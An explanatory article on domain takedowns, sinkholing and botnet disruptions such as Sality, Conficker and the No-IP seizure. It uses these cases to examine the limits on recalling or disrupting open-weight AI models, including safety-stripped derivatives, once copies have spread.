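# What domain takedowns and botnet disruption teach about containing AI models that have been widely copied

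## What can be disrupted online, and what changes when a model has been copied?

Domain takedowns and botnet disruptions are two of the main ways police, companies and volunteers act against online crime when they cannot arrest the people behind it. A disruption is any action that aims to stop or hinder harmful activity online, with or without an arrest. A takedown is a disruption that removes or seizes a particular domain, server, account or file so that nobody can reach it. In one disruption on August 31, 2026, a security company and police forces in several countries cut more than 15,000 infected computers off from the operator of Sality, a criminal network that had run since 2003. According to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, the authorities announced no arrests, and the operator remained at large.

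The same methods could be used against AI models. Some developers publish their models as files that anyone can download, and other people alter those files, sometimes for harmful purposes, and share the results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an evidence survey that grew out of a 2023 summit of world leaders, found that image generators modified in this way had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A website can delete such a model, but the effect depends on what the copies already in circulation need to keep working, which is much less than a criminal website or a botnet needs.

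### Names, hosts and infected machines

Every computer that serves a website has a numeric IP address. A domain name, such as example.org, is a readable label for that address, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates the name into the address. Tucows compares the system to an old phone book in *The Power of a Registrar*.

A website depends on several separate businesses, according to *Domain Name Industry* by ICANN, the non-profit that helps coordinate names and numbers across the internet. One of more than a thousand accredited registrars sells the domain name. A registry keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com. A hosting provider supplies the IP address and the server space for the site's pages. Since different companies often handle the name and the pages, an action against one can leave the other untouched. Tucows, a registrar, describes its power as a single imprecise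 tool. It can stop a name from leading anywhere, but the pages stay online for anyone who types the IP address, and only the hosting provider can remove them.

A botnet is a network of machines that criminals have infected with malicious software (malware) and control remotely. The owners typically do not know, according to the US Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. In many botnets, the infected machines contact a command server for orders. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices in total, mostly household items such as web cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The operators sold access to other criminals, who used the devices to flood websites and networks with traffic. One of the four, Aisuru, issued more than 200,000 attack commands, according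 to court documents cited in the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026). Because every attack began with an order, the American part of the operation targeted the systems that issued the orders.

The Sality botnet had no command server for defenders to seize. Its infected machines passed instructions directly to one another, in a peer-to-peer network, so defenders had to break the links between them.

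### Weights, derivatives and hubs

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. The report says that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the resulting weights are a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

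Many companies keep their models' weights to themselves. People who use Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, send requests over the internet to computers that run the model. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, have weights that anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in ability.

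A derivative is a model made by modifying an existing one, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on additional data. Developers make derivatives to adapt a model to a neglected language or to legal drafting, for example. A safety-stripped model is a derivative from which someone has deliberately removed the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Quantization makes a smaller copy of a model by storing each weight less precisely. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The answers usually get a little worse, but the smaller file fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

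People find all of these on model hubs, which are websites or registries for sharing and downloading models, such as Hugging Face, Civitai and Ollama's library. Some uploads come from redistributors, who repackage another person's model, usually in compressed form, and publish the copy.

### Four targets and three cases

A disruption can target four things. The first is a running instance, which is a machine currently doing the work, such as an infected camera or a server answering customers' requests. The second is the channel that connects instances to the person directing them. The third is a supplier, which is any business that provides something the activity needs, such as a domain name, server space or payment processing. The fourth is the stored file containing the malware or model, which may not be running.

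Comparing three cases best shows how much each target matters: an infected home computer in a botnet, a laptop whose owner has downloaded a model stripped of its safeguards, and a website that sells access to that same model and runs it on rented servers.

Defenders have to find running instances before they can act on them. Botnet machines are often detectable because they contact other machines for orders, and their owners are victims who would be glad to have the infection removed. For example, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reported in November that US authorities had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized related domains. They blamed Gootloader for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, on at least 44 victims in the United States. The website in the example is also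 findable, since its customers have to find it, and its hosting provider can switch the servers off. The laptop has no such visible activity. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists among the risks of open release that the developer can no longer observe or trace what people do with the model. Unlike botnet victims, the laptop's owner wants the software there. Police with a warrant could take the machine, but only after other evidence had led them to its owner.

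Defenders usually disrupt a botnet by cutting the channel its operators use to control it. Once the Sality machines were isolated, they could receive neither download instructions nor new malware, and they now report to a sinkhole, a server that defenders run in place of the criminals' own. But CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), an account by the security company that did the technical work, warns that malware already on the machines stays active until somebody removes it. For eight years Sality's main payload had been a program that watches the clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses and replaces them with the operator's own. That program presumably needs no further orders to keep stealing, and in that respect it is the part of the botnet most like a downloaded model.

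The website's customers usually reach its servers through a domain name, and seizing the name breaks that channel until the seller sets up another name. The laptop has no such channel, because its owner types a request and the model computes an answer on the same machine, so nothing needs to cross a network.

Botnet operators depend on ordinary firms for much of what they need. Command servers often run inside legitimate cloud services, according to TechTarget's *command-and-control server (C&C server)*, and the March 2026 operation seized domains and virtual servers registered or hosted with ordinary firms. The Justice Department thanked Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, DigitalOcean and PayPal, among others, for their help.

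A website that sells access to a model depends even more on suppliers. It needs a registrar, a host with powerful chips and a way to take payment. Instead of running the model itself, it may buy answers from an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own hardware and sells access to them. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), whoever hosts a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model altogether. A developer loses all of these powers over a copy that someone else has downloaded.

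Once a model has been downloaded to a laptop, the laptop can run it without a supplier and needs only electricity. This works only for models small enough to fit in the laptop's memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, which is more than a laptop's memory holds. Anyone who wants to run a model that large must buy expensive hardware or rent it, and the rental company can end the contract.

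Defenders can also try to remove the file itself. Deleting malware from an infected computer ends the infection if it removes every copy, which is hard. Sality attached itself to other programs and spread through shared drives, so infections kept coming back without any effort from the operator. The copy of a model that defenders can most easily reach is the one on a hub. Bengio and colleagues judge in their 2026 report that removal from a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated ones can still get the model if others have stored it or uploaded it elsewhere.

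The laptop and the website can both keep running the model after the hub deletes its copy, because each has its own. The website is still vulnerable because it has to take requests from strangers over a network, on machines that belong to somebody else.

### Why a developer cannot take weights back

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, states that a developer who has published a model's weights has "no way to implement a wholesale rollback", which means that nobody can withdraw every copy at once. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote this at the start of *Deep Ignorance*, their study of tamper-resistant models. The February 2026 edition repeats the statement almost word for word and lists the irreversibility of release among its key points on open-weight models.

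A developer cannot recall an open model once others have copied it. There is no complete list of who has a copy, since anyone who downloads the model can pass it on without the hosting hub's knowledge, and the developer cannot remotely delete files from other people's computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a developer who discovers a hazard in a closed model can patch or withdraw it, but that nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing open copies that already exist.

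The other is repair. When the developer of a hosted model fixes a fault, the fix reaches every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues (2026) note, cannot guarantee that users will adopt it. Someone who values the old version for its faults has good reason to keep it. Labelling has the same problem. A hosted service can attach a hidden mark to whatever its model generates, but a person who runs the weights on their own computer can leave the mark out or remove it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes what a developer does before release more important.

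Criminals also have trouble fixing software once copies of it have spread. Sality's operator could not update the part of the malware that spread the infection, because any new version would have competed with the old one for the same files. The network therefore kept its original weaknesses for two decades, until CrowdStrike used them. The difficulty of patching scattered copies can hurt either side, depending on which one wants the patch.

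The reports' statement follows from how files work, so it does not depend on a count of copies. But it concerns only "wholesale" removal, and withdrawing a model can still partly succeed. A model that its developer withdraws after an hour will generally leave fewer copies behind than one that has been on a hub for a year, and a person who cannot find a copy in a few minutes may give up. Irreversibility also has benefits. A firm that runs a model on its own machines keeps its sensitive data in-house and need not fear that a distant provider will switch the model off. Both are among the reasons people want open weights.

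Seizing a domain, running a sinkhole, shutting down a server and deleting a file from a hub each act on one of the four targets. With a copied model, most of those targets exist only when someone sells access to it, rents hardware to run it or looks for a new copy. Which disruption methods still work once people have copied a model?

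## How does a domain takedown work, and why does it depend on registrars?

Researchers have mostly measured takedowns of fake bank pages, spam shops and illegal images. A website that sells access to a harmful model would rely on the same kinds of suppliers, so these takedowns are the best evidence of what its seller would face.

### A fake bank and its suppliers

Suppose a criminal copies a bank's login page to collect customers' passwords, a fraud known as phishing. The criminal rents server space, registers a domain name that resembles the bank's, and signs up with a traffic-shielding service such as Cloudflare. Visitors' requests go to the service, which fetches the pages from the server and passes them on. The service absorbs floods of junk traffic and hides the server's IP address.

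The registrar that sold a domain name can put it on "clientHold", a status that makes the registry stop publishing the name in the DNS. This takes minutes, although computers that recently looked up the name may keep the old answer, for up to two days if it is a .com name. The registrar can also lock the name so that the criminal cannot move it to another registrar. ICANN's *Advisory* on its abuse rules warns that a hold stops everything that uses the name, including email. The registry can impose the same hold, whichever registrar sold the name.

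The hosting provider can be more precise than the registrar. It can delete the fake login page or close the account within minutes of deciding to. But many phishing pages sit on machines that criminals have broken into, such as the server of a neglected blog, and someone must also fix the security hole that let them in. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, found that criminals broke into about 22% of such machines again within 24 weeks.

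The shielding service can stop forwarding requests or put a warning in front of the site. This doesn't remove the site, and its owner can point the domain name directly at the server or hire another shielding service. The service may be most useful as a source of the server's real address, which a complainant needs to find the host.

In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) attributed about half of the phishing addresses they saw reported to one gang, known as rock-phish. The gang kept its fake bank websites on hidden servers and relayed visitors through hacked machines. When a defender removed one relay, the domain name switched to another. "Fast-flux" networks pointed a name at five or ten machines at once, sometimes changing them every 20 minutes. The only practical way to stop either kind of site was to suspend its domain name, which left the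 decision to the registrar.

That decision was hard because the gang used meaningless names such as lof80.info, which didn't resemble a bank's, and a provider that inspected a relay found no bank pages on it. In 2007 Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam sources, had a public dispute with Austria's nic.at because nic.at initially refused to remove the gang's names.

### Three ways to make a supplier act

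The most common route to a takedown in phishing cases is a voluntary report. Someone sends the registrar or host the page's address and a screenshot, and the recipient decides what to do. In *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime*, Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues describe the people who do this work as a volunteer defence led by security companies, infrastructure operators and vigilantes. Police and courts seldom take part, and in 2008 no law anywhere specified what a phishing notice had to contain. Around 2003, when phishing was new, complainants often had more success if they pointed out that the page copied the bank's logos and text. Copyright complaints have also worked against cracked software.

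A report is easy to file, and the recipient may accept a false one. In 2003 Oxford researchers posted an extract from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is out of copyright, on a British and an American host, then complained anonymously that it infringed copyright. The British host removed it. The American host asked for a declaration under penalty of perjury, which the researchers refused to give. In a similar Dutch test, seven of ten hosts removed an out-of-copyright text, taking between three hours and three days.

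Microsoft usually fights botnets by suing their unknown operators as "John Does", typically for computer fraud and misuse of its trademarks. It asks a federal judge for a temporary restraining order, which requires American registries or registrars to hand over the listed domains at a set time. The judge hears the request in secret, with only Microsoft present, because the operators could move to new domains if they were warned. Microsoft then notifies the defendants, and the order lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it or replaces it with a longer injunction. The operators rarely appear in court, so Microsoft generally wins by default. In its first case of this kind, in February 2010, Microsoft cut off 277 .com domains that the Waledac spam botnet used.

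In a criminal case, investigators swear that there is probable cause to connect a domain with a crime, and a judge signs a seizure warrant. The registry or registrar then redirects the name, often to a page with police logos. The owner usually learns of the seizure only when the site disappears.

Both kinds of court order can take weeks or months to prepare and then take effect within hours. They bind only firms under the court's jurisdiction. Verisign, the registry for .com, is in Virginia, so an American order can reach any .com name, even one sold by a foreign registrar. An American order has no such power over names ending in .ru. Sellers of attacks that flood websites with traffic have moved away from American registrars.

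### Why the worse material stayed online longer

Moore and Clayton's measurements suggest that how quickly a site is removed depends mostly on whether someone with a strong reason to remove it is asking. In spring 2007 they checked several thousand phishing sites twice an hour. The average site stayed up for 62 hours, but a few long-lived sites raised that average, and half were gone within 20 hours. They estimated from visitor logs that a typical site caught 18 people if it lasted a day, and eight more on each day after that. Banks were removing sites quickly enough to reduce the damage but not to prevent it.

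For the 2008 paper they compared different kinds of illegal site. The table gives lifetimes in hours.

| Kind of site | Who pressed for removal | Sites | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free web space, known to the impersonated company | The company | 240 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Phishing on free web space, unknown to the company | Not the company | 155 | 114.7 | 29 |
| Phishing on fast-flux networks | Mostly banks | 314 | 96.1 | 25.5 |
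| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 696 | 222.2 | 24.5 |
| Recruitment of money launderers | Volunteers, as a low priority | 67 | 308.2 | 188 |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and national police | 2,585 | 719 | 288 |
| Pharmacies on a fast-flux network | Apparently almost nobody | 82 | 1,370.7 | 1,404.5 |

A median of zero means that most of the sites were gone before the researchers first visited. The two rows on free web space are the most informative, since the sites impersonated the same two brands on the same kind of hosting. These sites lasted about four hours on average when the company knew of them and nearly five days when it did not. The sites the company missed may have differed in other ways, but the fast-flux rows show a similar pattern, with pharmacies lasting 14 times as long as phishing sites that used the same evasive technique.

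Banks were also selective about which sites they pursued. None went after the sites that recruited people to launder stolen money, even though those sites served the criminals who were robbing the banks. Any one bank would have paid for the removal while its competitors shared the benefit.

Child sexual abuse images were illegal almost everywhere but stayed up for 30 days on average. Moore and Clayton attribute this to how the work was divided. Britain's hotline, the Internet Watch Foundation, contacted British hosts directly, and British sites reportedly came down within 48 hours. For a site abroad, it passed the report to that country's police, and perhaps to a local hotline, and took no further action. The foundation told the researchers that contacting foreign hosts would be "treading on other people's toes". The report then passed from a national agency to a local force and on to the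 host. Police also had reasons to wait, since they wanted evidence and arrests, and their budgets were tight. A bank's contractor, by contrast, emailed the host directly, whatever country it was in.

The gap partly reflects which sites the researchers chose. The four-hour figure covers only the phishing sites that two famous brands knew about. But the images also lasted more than ten times as long as the broader 62-hour average from 2007. The researchers did not know how the sites with the images were hosted, so evasive techniques may account for some of the difference. The delay also mattered more for the images, because they do harm for as long as they are up, while a phishing site does little harm once the emails that advertise it stop.

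### What spammers did when registrars tightened their rules

Removing domain names one at a time leaves criminals free to buy more, so defenders have also tried to make names harder to get. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) tracked two such attempts in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* by matching domain registrations with links in spam.

China's registry had sold .cn names for one yuan, about 10 to 15 US cents, and spammers bought them in bulk. From December 14, 2009, it required paper documents and restricted who could register, and the lowest price rose to about 69 yuan, or $10. Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost at once, but they kept using their stockpile for about six weeks, so they lost little of what they had already paid. By mid-January they were registering Russian .ru names as fast as they had registered .cn names. The total volume of spam did not change.

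The second attempt targeted names already in use. In September 2010 eNom, a large American registrar that critics had accused of ignoring complaints, agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues identified 14,286 .com names that appeared in spam that September and October and led to pharmacies. Of the 1,223 registered through eNom, 67% were put on hold and 12% moved to another registrar. A hundred of the names that moved, all belonging to one pharmacy sales network, went to the same registrar within three days. The suspensions hurt spammers more than the Chinese rules had, because many names stopped working.

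But eNom had sold only 9% of the pharmacy names, and most of its suspensions came on December 22, more than seven weeks after the researchers stopped collecting the spam. An earlier study of one botnet found that spammers used a name for less than six days on average. Suspending a name after spammers have finished using it does them little harm. Liu and colleagues concluded that a higher minimum price worldwide would probably slow spammers down, though everyone else who buys a name would pay more too, and that if only one seller raised its price, spammers would mostly move to another.

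Criminals still favour particular registrars. *INFERMAL*, a study for ICANN (Nosyk, Korczyński et al., 2025), describes an abnormally high concentration of malicious registrations at a handful of them. According to Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market*, five registrars accounted for half of the blocklisted names created in 2025 under generic endings such as .com. Pressure on those five could affect a lot of abuse at once, but the Chinese case suggests that buyers would look for another registrar.

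### ICANN's rules since 2024

Until 2024, ICANN's contract required registrars to investigate and respond to reports of abuse but did not explicitly require them to stop it. Under amendments that took effect on April 5, 2024, a registrar with "actionable evidence" that a name is being used for abuse must promptly take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt the abuse. A registry must pass the evidence to the registrar or act itself. Registrars approved the change with 94% of the vote and registries with 80%, according to GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the committee through which governments advise ICANN.

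The duty covers only malicious software, botnets, phishing, pharming (redirecting people to fake sites), and spam that delivers any of these. It does not apply to domains with country endings such as .ru. It also does not cover a site that sells access to a safety-stripped model, unless the site does one of the listed things. ICANN sets no deadline for registrars to act. In its examples of good practice, a registrar acts within two business days to suspend a five-day-old domain that leads to a fake bank login, and within three to ask a car dealership to clean up a hacked page on its established domain.

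ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) counted 463 investigations under the new rules up to December 5, 2025, and four formal notices of breach. The cases led directly to action against more than 22,000 domains. By April 2026 the total had passed 25,000, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*. That total is small compared with the roughly 10,000 phishing and malware reports that the DNS Research Federation, a research group, receives every day. ICANN's staff argue that the larger effect comes from making firms fix their procedures. One registry that did so then found and dealt with more than 450,000 malicious names within a few months.

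Between July 2025 and June 2026, ICANN closed 97% of its abuse complaints as invalid (ICANN, 2026). "Invalid" means that ICANN had no contractual grounds to act, so the site may still be harmful. One group sent hundreds of reports to registrars and complained to ICANN on the same day, before any registrar could have responded.

Whether registrars now act faster depends on how one counts. The DNS Research Federation found that registrars and registries disabled 13% of reported names within 24 hours in September 2024 and 20% by early 2025. Over the same period, the share disabled within seven days rose from 20% to 55%. *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*, from the Dutch registry SIDN, reports successful action on 94% of abuse reports by the end of 2024, up from 84% before ICANN's new rules. The NetBeacon Institute found between 80% and 90%, but it allows 30 days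 and apparently also counts removals by hosts. The Federation counts only names disabled by registrars or registries, so it misses pages that hosts deleted. Its 24-hour figure is still more useful for phishing, because most attacks are over within a day. However, its data begin five months after the rules took effect, so they cannot show what the rules changed.

Registries, which deal with far fewer customers directly, made 64% of the suspensions that came within a day. Registrars overtook them only when the Federation counted all suspensions made within 90 days. Hosts may be improving faster than registrars. *Botnet Spotlight* (Arnold, 2026), an analysis for Spamhaus, found that in the second half of 2025 the number of live botnet command servers fell by 43% on Amazon's network and 41% on Google's, while the number of domains used for such servers rose at almost every registrar it tracked.

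The amendments leave another gap because they cover only the reported domain, while criminals buy domains in batches. An ICANN working group is drafting a rule that would require registrars to check a customer's other domains once one proves abusive. The group aims to publish its first report by February 2027. ICANN has postponed separate work on limiting new customers' access to automated bulk buying.

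### The No-IP seizure

Mistakes also do more harm when action is faster and broader. No-IP, a service run by the Nevada company Vitalwerks, gives people a fixed name for a home computer or camera whose IP address keeps changing. Each customer gets a subdomain, such as mycamera.example.org, under a domain that No-IP owns. Criminals also used the service to communicate with infected computers.

In June 2014 Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for a restraining order to help it disrupt two families of malware, Bladabindi and Jenxcus. It named Vitalwerks, the company that runs No-IP, as a defendant, and the judge granted the order without hearing from the company. On June 30 Microsoft took control of more than 20 of No-IP's domains. It meant to block the roughly 18,000 subdomains it had linked to malware and let all other traffic through, but its servers failed to pass on the legitimate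 requests. No-IP said about 1.8 million customers lost service, on about four million subdomains. By those figures, fewer than one in 200 of the affected subdomains was on Microsoft's list.

No-IP also said Microsoft had never contacted it before going to court, and that it would have blocked the subdomains if asked. Microsoft began returning the domains within days, and the two companies settled on July 9. Microsoft said Vitalwerks had not been knowingly involved with the malware, blamed the outage on a technical error and expressed regret to the customers. The other terms are confidential.

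The error was possible because No-IP's customers shared its domains. A registrar or registry can act only on a whole domain, so a hold on No-IP's names would have cut off every customer using them. A hold on a model hub's domain would likewise cut off thousands of harmless models along with the harmful ones. For abuse on a subdomain, ICANN's guidance is that the registrar might notify the domain's owner, the site's operator or the host, any of whom may be able to remove only the harmful page.

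## How does sinkholing cut a botnet off, and what does it leave behind?

Sinkholing keeps a botnet's domain name working but points it to a server that defenders run. The infected machines keep requesting commands and receive none, and every request reveals the IP address it came from. If a registrar puts the domain on hold instead, the machines still can't reach their command server, but nobody learns where they are. Zeigast's *Conficker Sinkhole* describes how defenders sinkholed one botnet by registering each domain, using name servers they controlled to answer lookups, and directing the machines' requests to a specially designed web server that sent nothing back.

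How much defenders must control depends on how the malware finds its orders.

### Fixed domains

In the simplest design, the malware contains the domain name of its command server. An infected machine looks up the name, downloads any waiting instructions and checks again later. A defender who controls the name can point it to a sinkhole server, and the machines will connect there the next time they check. To get control of the name, the defender needs the registrar or registry to cooperate, either voluntarily or under a court order.

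Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) calls a single meeting point the weakest link of a botnet, because an operator who loses it can lose every machine at once. Operators therefore wrote multiple domain names into their malware, typically a few dozen according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. Defenders then had to take over all the names at about the same time, because the operator could use any that remained to send the machines a new list.

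### Domains that change every day

Some malware uses a domain-generation algorithm instead of a fixed list of domain names. The algorithm turns the date into a list of meaningless names. The operator runs the same algorithm, registers one of the day's names and puts a server behind it, and the infected machines try names until one responds. Defenders can extract the algorithm from the malware and work out the lists for the coming weeks, but they then have to register or block the names before the operator registers one. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) points out that defenders have to do this for every name, every day, because the operator needs only one.

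The Conficker worm, which spread by itself between Windows computers, forced defenders to try registering domain names before a botnet's operators could, on a large scale. It appeared on November 21, 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. The first version generated 250 names a day under five endings, including .com and .org. A second version, released on December 29, generated its own 250 under eight endings. Researchers began by buying the names commercially, but buying 500 a day would have cost thousands of dollars daily for the foreseeable future, according to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009). In late 2008, the security company FireEye and its partners had used the same approach to keep the operators of Srizbi, a spam botnet, from regaining control for about two weeks. The operators regained it when FireEye could no longer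 afford to register the names.

Conficker's author had also prepared for other people registering the names. Infected machines accepted an update only if it was digitally signed with the author's secret key. A defender who held a Conficker domain could count the machines and keep orders from them, but could not order them to delete the worm. Police were later able to do that with Emotet after seizing its operators' servers.

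In late January 2009 Microsoft asked Neustar, which ran the .biz registry, to help register or block Conficker's names. Neustar asked ICANN to waive its registration fees, and ICANN agreed, though it had never received such a request. Neustar, Verisign and Afilias together ran all five domain endings that the first version used. The Chinese authorities, whose .cn ending was on the second version's list, also cooperated sooner than expected. On February 12 the coalition announced itself as the Conficker Working Group. It had already registered every name for the next ten days.

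Some names on the lists already had owners. Southwest Airlines owned one that infected computers were due to contact on March 13, and millions of them trying to connect could have slowed or stopped the airline's website. Southwest redirected the name to a sinkhole. The group researched each such name and had registries take down those it could not verify as legitimate. It occasionally took down a legitimate site by mistake and then returned it.

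The group also missed two names, on March 10 and March 17, because of human error. Every machine with one of the early versions tried all 250 of its names, so the author needed only one unguarded name to reach any of them that was online that day. The author used the two missed names to move more machines to a new version. According to the Rendon Group, nearly a million machines moved in total.

### What 50,000 names a day did to the odds

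Most researchers call the new version Conficker C, although Microsoft calls it D. From April 1, 2009, it generated 50,000 names a day across 110 endings, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). Each machine tried a random 500 of them once a day, so it had a 1% chance of trying any particular name.

Suppose the defenders miss one name every day and the author registers it. Each machine has a 1% chance of trying that day's name, so the chance that it tries none of them in 30 days is 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 74%. The author would therefore reach about 26% of the machines within 30 days. Symantec's looser estimate was a third of the botnet within a month. Adding up 1% for each day gives 30%, which is close to that estimate but counts some machines more than once.

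If the defenders miss ten names every day, the machine has 300 chances to try one over 30 days. The probability that it tries none is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the author has about a 95% chance of reaching it. Ten names are 0.02% of the daily list, so a group that blocked the other 99.98% could still lose nearly the whole botnet in a month.

These figures assume that every machine is online every day and that a missed name works all day. Defenders can make up for some missed names by shutting them down quickly. If they shut one down after six hours, only about a quarter of the machines due to try it that day will have done so. With one missed name a day, the chance of reaching a given machine over 30 days then falls from 26% to about 7%.

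Conficker C also gave its author less reach. A single domain name that defenders missed had been enough to reach the early versions, but with Conficker C it reached only about one machine in a hundred. Symantec suggested that the author may have wanted to protect the command server, since more than three million machines contacting it at once could have overwhelmed it.

To block the new list, the working group needed cooperation from the registries of more than 100 country-code domains, and it had less than three weeks to get it. As SecurityWeek explained, these registries generally have no formal relationship with ICANN and are often bound by local law. Some said they needed a court order to block a name that somebody had already registered, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The great majority cooperated, and on April 1 the group blocked every name.

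About a week later, the author updated the machines anyway. Conficker C could also pass programs directly between infected machines, and the author used this to install spam software and a fake antivirus program that sold for $50 to $100. According to Asghari and colleagues, close to a million people bought the program. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people connected with the $72 million scheme.

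The group kept blocking names because millions of machines still had the early versions, which could update only through domains. Nearly all the country registries agreed to help until the end of 2009, but some later stopped blocking names for Conficker C. They complained about the staff time it took, and some doubted that their national laws allowed it.

### Peer lists and the end of Sality

In a peer-to-peer botnet such as Sality, each infected machine keeps a list of other infected machines and exchanges orders with them. The operator can send an order to a few machines and let it spread. Defenders therefore have to change the lists on the infected machines.

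Sality's lists contained what CrowdStrike calls super peers, infected machines that others could reach from the open internet. Every 40 minutes, each machine checked whether the peers on its list were still online. Peers that answered gained reputation, while those that didn't lost it and eventually dropped off the list. The machines checked the signature on any payload they received, so CrowdStrike could not send them a program of its own. But they did not check who their peers were, so any reachable computer that answered correctly could join the network.

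CrowdStrike reverse-engineered the protocol and found a way to make machines discard real super peers from their lists during these checks. It then added its own sinkholes to the emptied lists. It started with the super peers, because they carried the network's traffic. Most of the other machines sat behind firewalls or routers that blocked incoming connections, so CrowdStrike waited for them to contact a sinkhole and then emptied their lists too. Meanwhile, police took down the web addresses that hosted Sality's payloads, because some machines still held lists of files to download.

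Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports that Europol traced the work behind the Sality operation back to 2017 and that the botnet infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* describes the same figure as 11 million unique IP addresses. The two measures differ because many internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses, so one machine can appear under dozens. Conficker's sinkholes recorded 223 million addresses in 2009, when estimates of the number of infected machines ranged from 5 to 13 million. Europol estimated that Sality had up to a million machines at its peak, and CrowdStrike counted just over 15,000 at the end.

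Other botnets have combined several of these designs. CrowdStrike also helped disrupt GameOver Zeus in 2014. Defenders had to sinkhole two large sets of generated domains, spread a false peer list through the network and disable the operator's own servers in one coordinated action, because the operator could have used any channel left open to regain control. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes a botnet with four separate channels. One hid the addresses of command servers in notes attached to transactions on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger with copies on many computers. No registrar or host can delete these notes, so defenders have to act against the servers they point to.

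### Machines that stay infected

A sinkhole stops new orders from reaching an infected machine but leaves the malware in place, so Sality's cryptocurrency-stealing malware could keep working. The machine also remains vulnerable to other criminals. Conficker, for example, disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs and blocked access to security websites, which left its victims less protected even when nobody was giving the worm orders.

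Members of the working group told the Rendon Group that cleaning up the infected computers was their biggest failure. Asghari and colleagues measured how slowly the clean-up went, using the sinkhole's records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Conficker suited this study because its creators had abandoned it, so the number of infected machines fell only when people cleaned or replaced them.

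Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. After the peak, the number of infected machines in the median country fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. The decline was about 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. In many countries, infected machines disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista did, which suggests that many of them were not replaced even when other old computers were.

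Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national programmes to get internet providers to warn infected customers and help them clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that machines in those countries recovered from Conficker faster. Only a handful of countries had such programmes, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. Providers may also have given Conficker a low priority because the sinkhole had made it harmless. Two North American providers that did warn customers said that some ignored repeated notices and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

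Asghari and colleagues also found that, over six weeks at the end of 2014, 15% of the IP addresses that contacted the GameOver Zeus sinkhole also appeared in Conficker's records. Changing and shared addresses may inflate that figure, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6%. They considered even this a large overlap, because each botnet had infected only a small share of internet users. They concluded that providers should clean up infected machines even when the botnet no longer poses a direct threat.

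### Devices that a rival took over

In August 2025 American prosecutors charged a 22-year-old Oregon man with running a botnet that had knocked the social network X offline earlier that year. The FBI's disruption of the botnet freed as many as 95,000 hacked devices, McMillan (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The FBI Destroyed an Internet Weapon, but Criminals Picked Up the Pieces*. Devices such as routers and security cameras can often belong to only one botnet at a time, so other criminals raced to take over the freed ones.

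Damian Menscher, a Google engineer, told the Journal that the operators of a rival botnet, Aisuru, seized more than a quarter of the devices and immediately began launching record-breaking attacks. On September 1, the internet company Cloudflare reported an attack that sent 11.5 trillion bits of junk data per second, enough to fill the download capacity of more than 50,000 home connections.

The FBI's operation took the devices from one criminal group but left them vulnerable to others. Some would probably have been at risk anyway, since botnet operators compete for devices even when police do nothing. But the operation released them all at once, which favored whoever could find and infect them fastest. The authorities acted against Aisuru itself seven months later, in March 2026.

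### Cleaning machines under a warrant

To make machines safe, somebody has to remove the malware and close the hole it came through. Police can ask the owners to do it, or they can remove the malware remotely with a court's permission, which they need because they would be entering and changing the victims' computers. Since December 2016, US federal rules have allowed one judge to issue a warrant for remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, so investigators don't have to apply separately in each.

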